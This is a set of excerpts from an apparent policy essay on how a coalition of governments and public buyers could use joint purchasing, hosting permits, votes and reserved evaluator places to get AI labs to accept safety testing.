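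Customers who lose one supplier will look for another, and the cheapest may be an open-weight model that nobody has tested. The coalition should therefore apply the same testing requirement to any company that hosts such a model for public bodies. Otherwise, its hospitals may leave a lab over weak tests and end up using a model that has not been tested at all.

Stanciuc reported in September that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. The United States and China will both take part. A coalition that arrives with a short common text and a list of labs that have already accepted it would be in a better position than the allies were at Évian.

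### How the five levers work for safety

**Withholding inputs** is the strongest lever in theory, but a cut-off over safety is very unlikely because the suppliers of chipmaking machines and memory have tied themselves to Washington. More modestly, a country that hosts data centres could make inspection a condition of the building permit. This would be a small burden on a lab and would give outsiders some information about what happens inside. A lab could still build elsewhere, so host countries would need to agree on the same condition.

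An alternative supplier helps buyers improve safety only if it is safer than the lab they are negotiating with. Threatening to switch to an open-weight model can help them negotiate lower prices, but on safety it may make matters worse. Buyers gain from competition between labs when one accepts their terms and another doesn't, because they can move their orders to the lab that accepts.

Joint purchasing looks like the most neglected source of bargaining power. In most countries, public bodies can write safety conditions into contracts without a treaty or new law, and if they agree on shared conditions, a lab doesn't have to answer a separate questionnaire from each buyer. These conditions cover only the models a lab sells, not those it keeps for itself.

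Votes helped win safety terms in the EU, where governments and the European Parliament could pass a law for a market that labs want to sell in. Votes won't bind the United States, and the UN General Assembly can't inspect a lab, but votes outside the EU can still establish a common definition of a serious incident, which every later contract or law will need.

**A reserved share** could consist of places for evaluators. Labs might guarantee each region a few testers with the same access as the British ones, which would meet the Call for Control's request that every region have trusted evaluation. Most holders of the satellite allotments never had the money to use them, so a coalition should secure salaries, training and computers for its testers in the same agreement.
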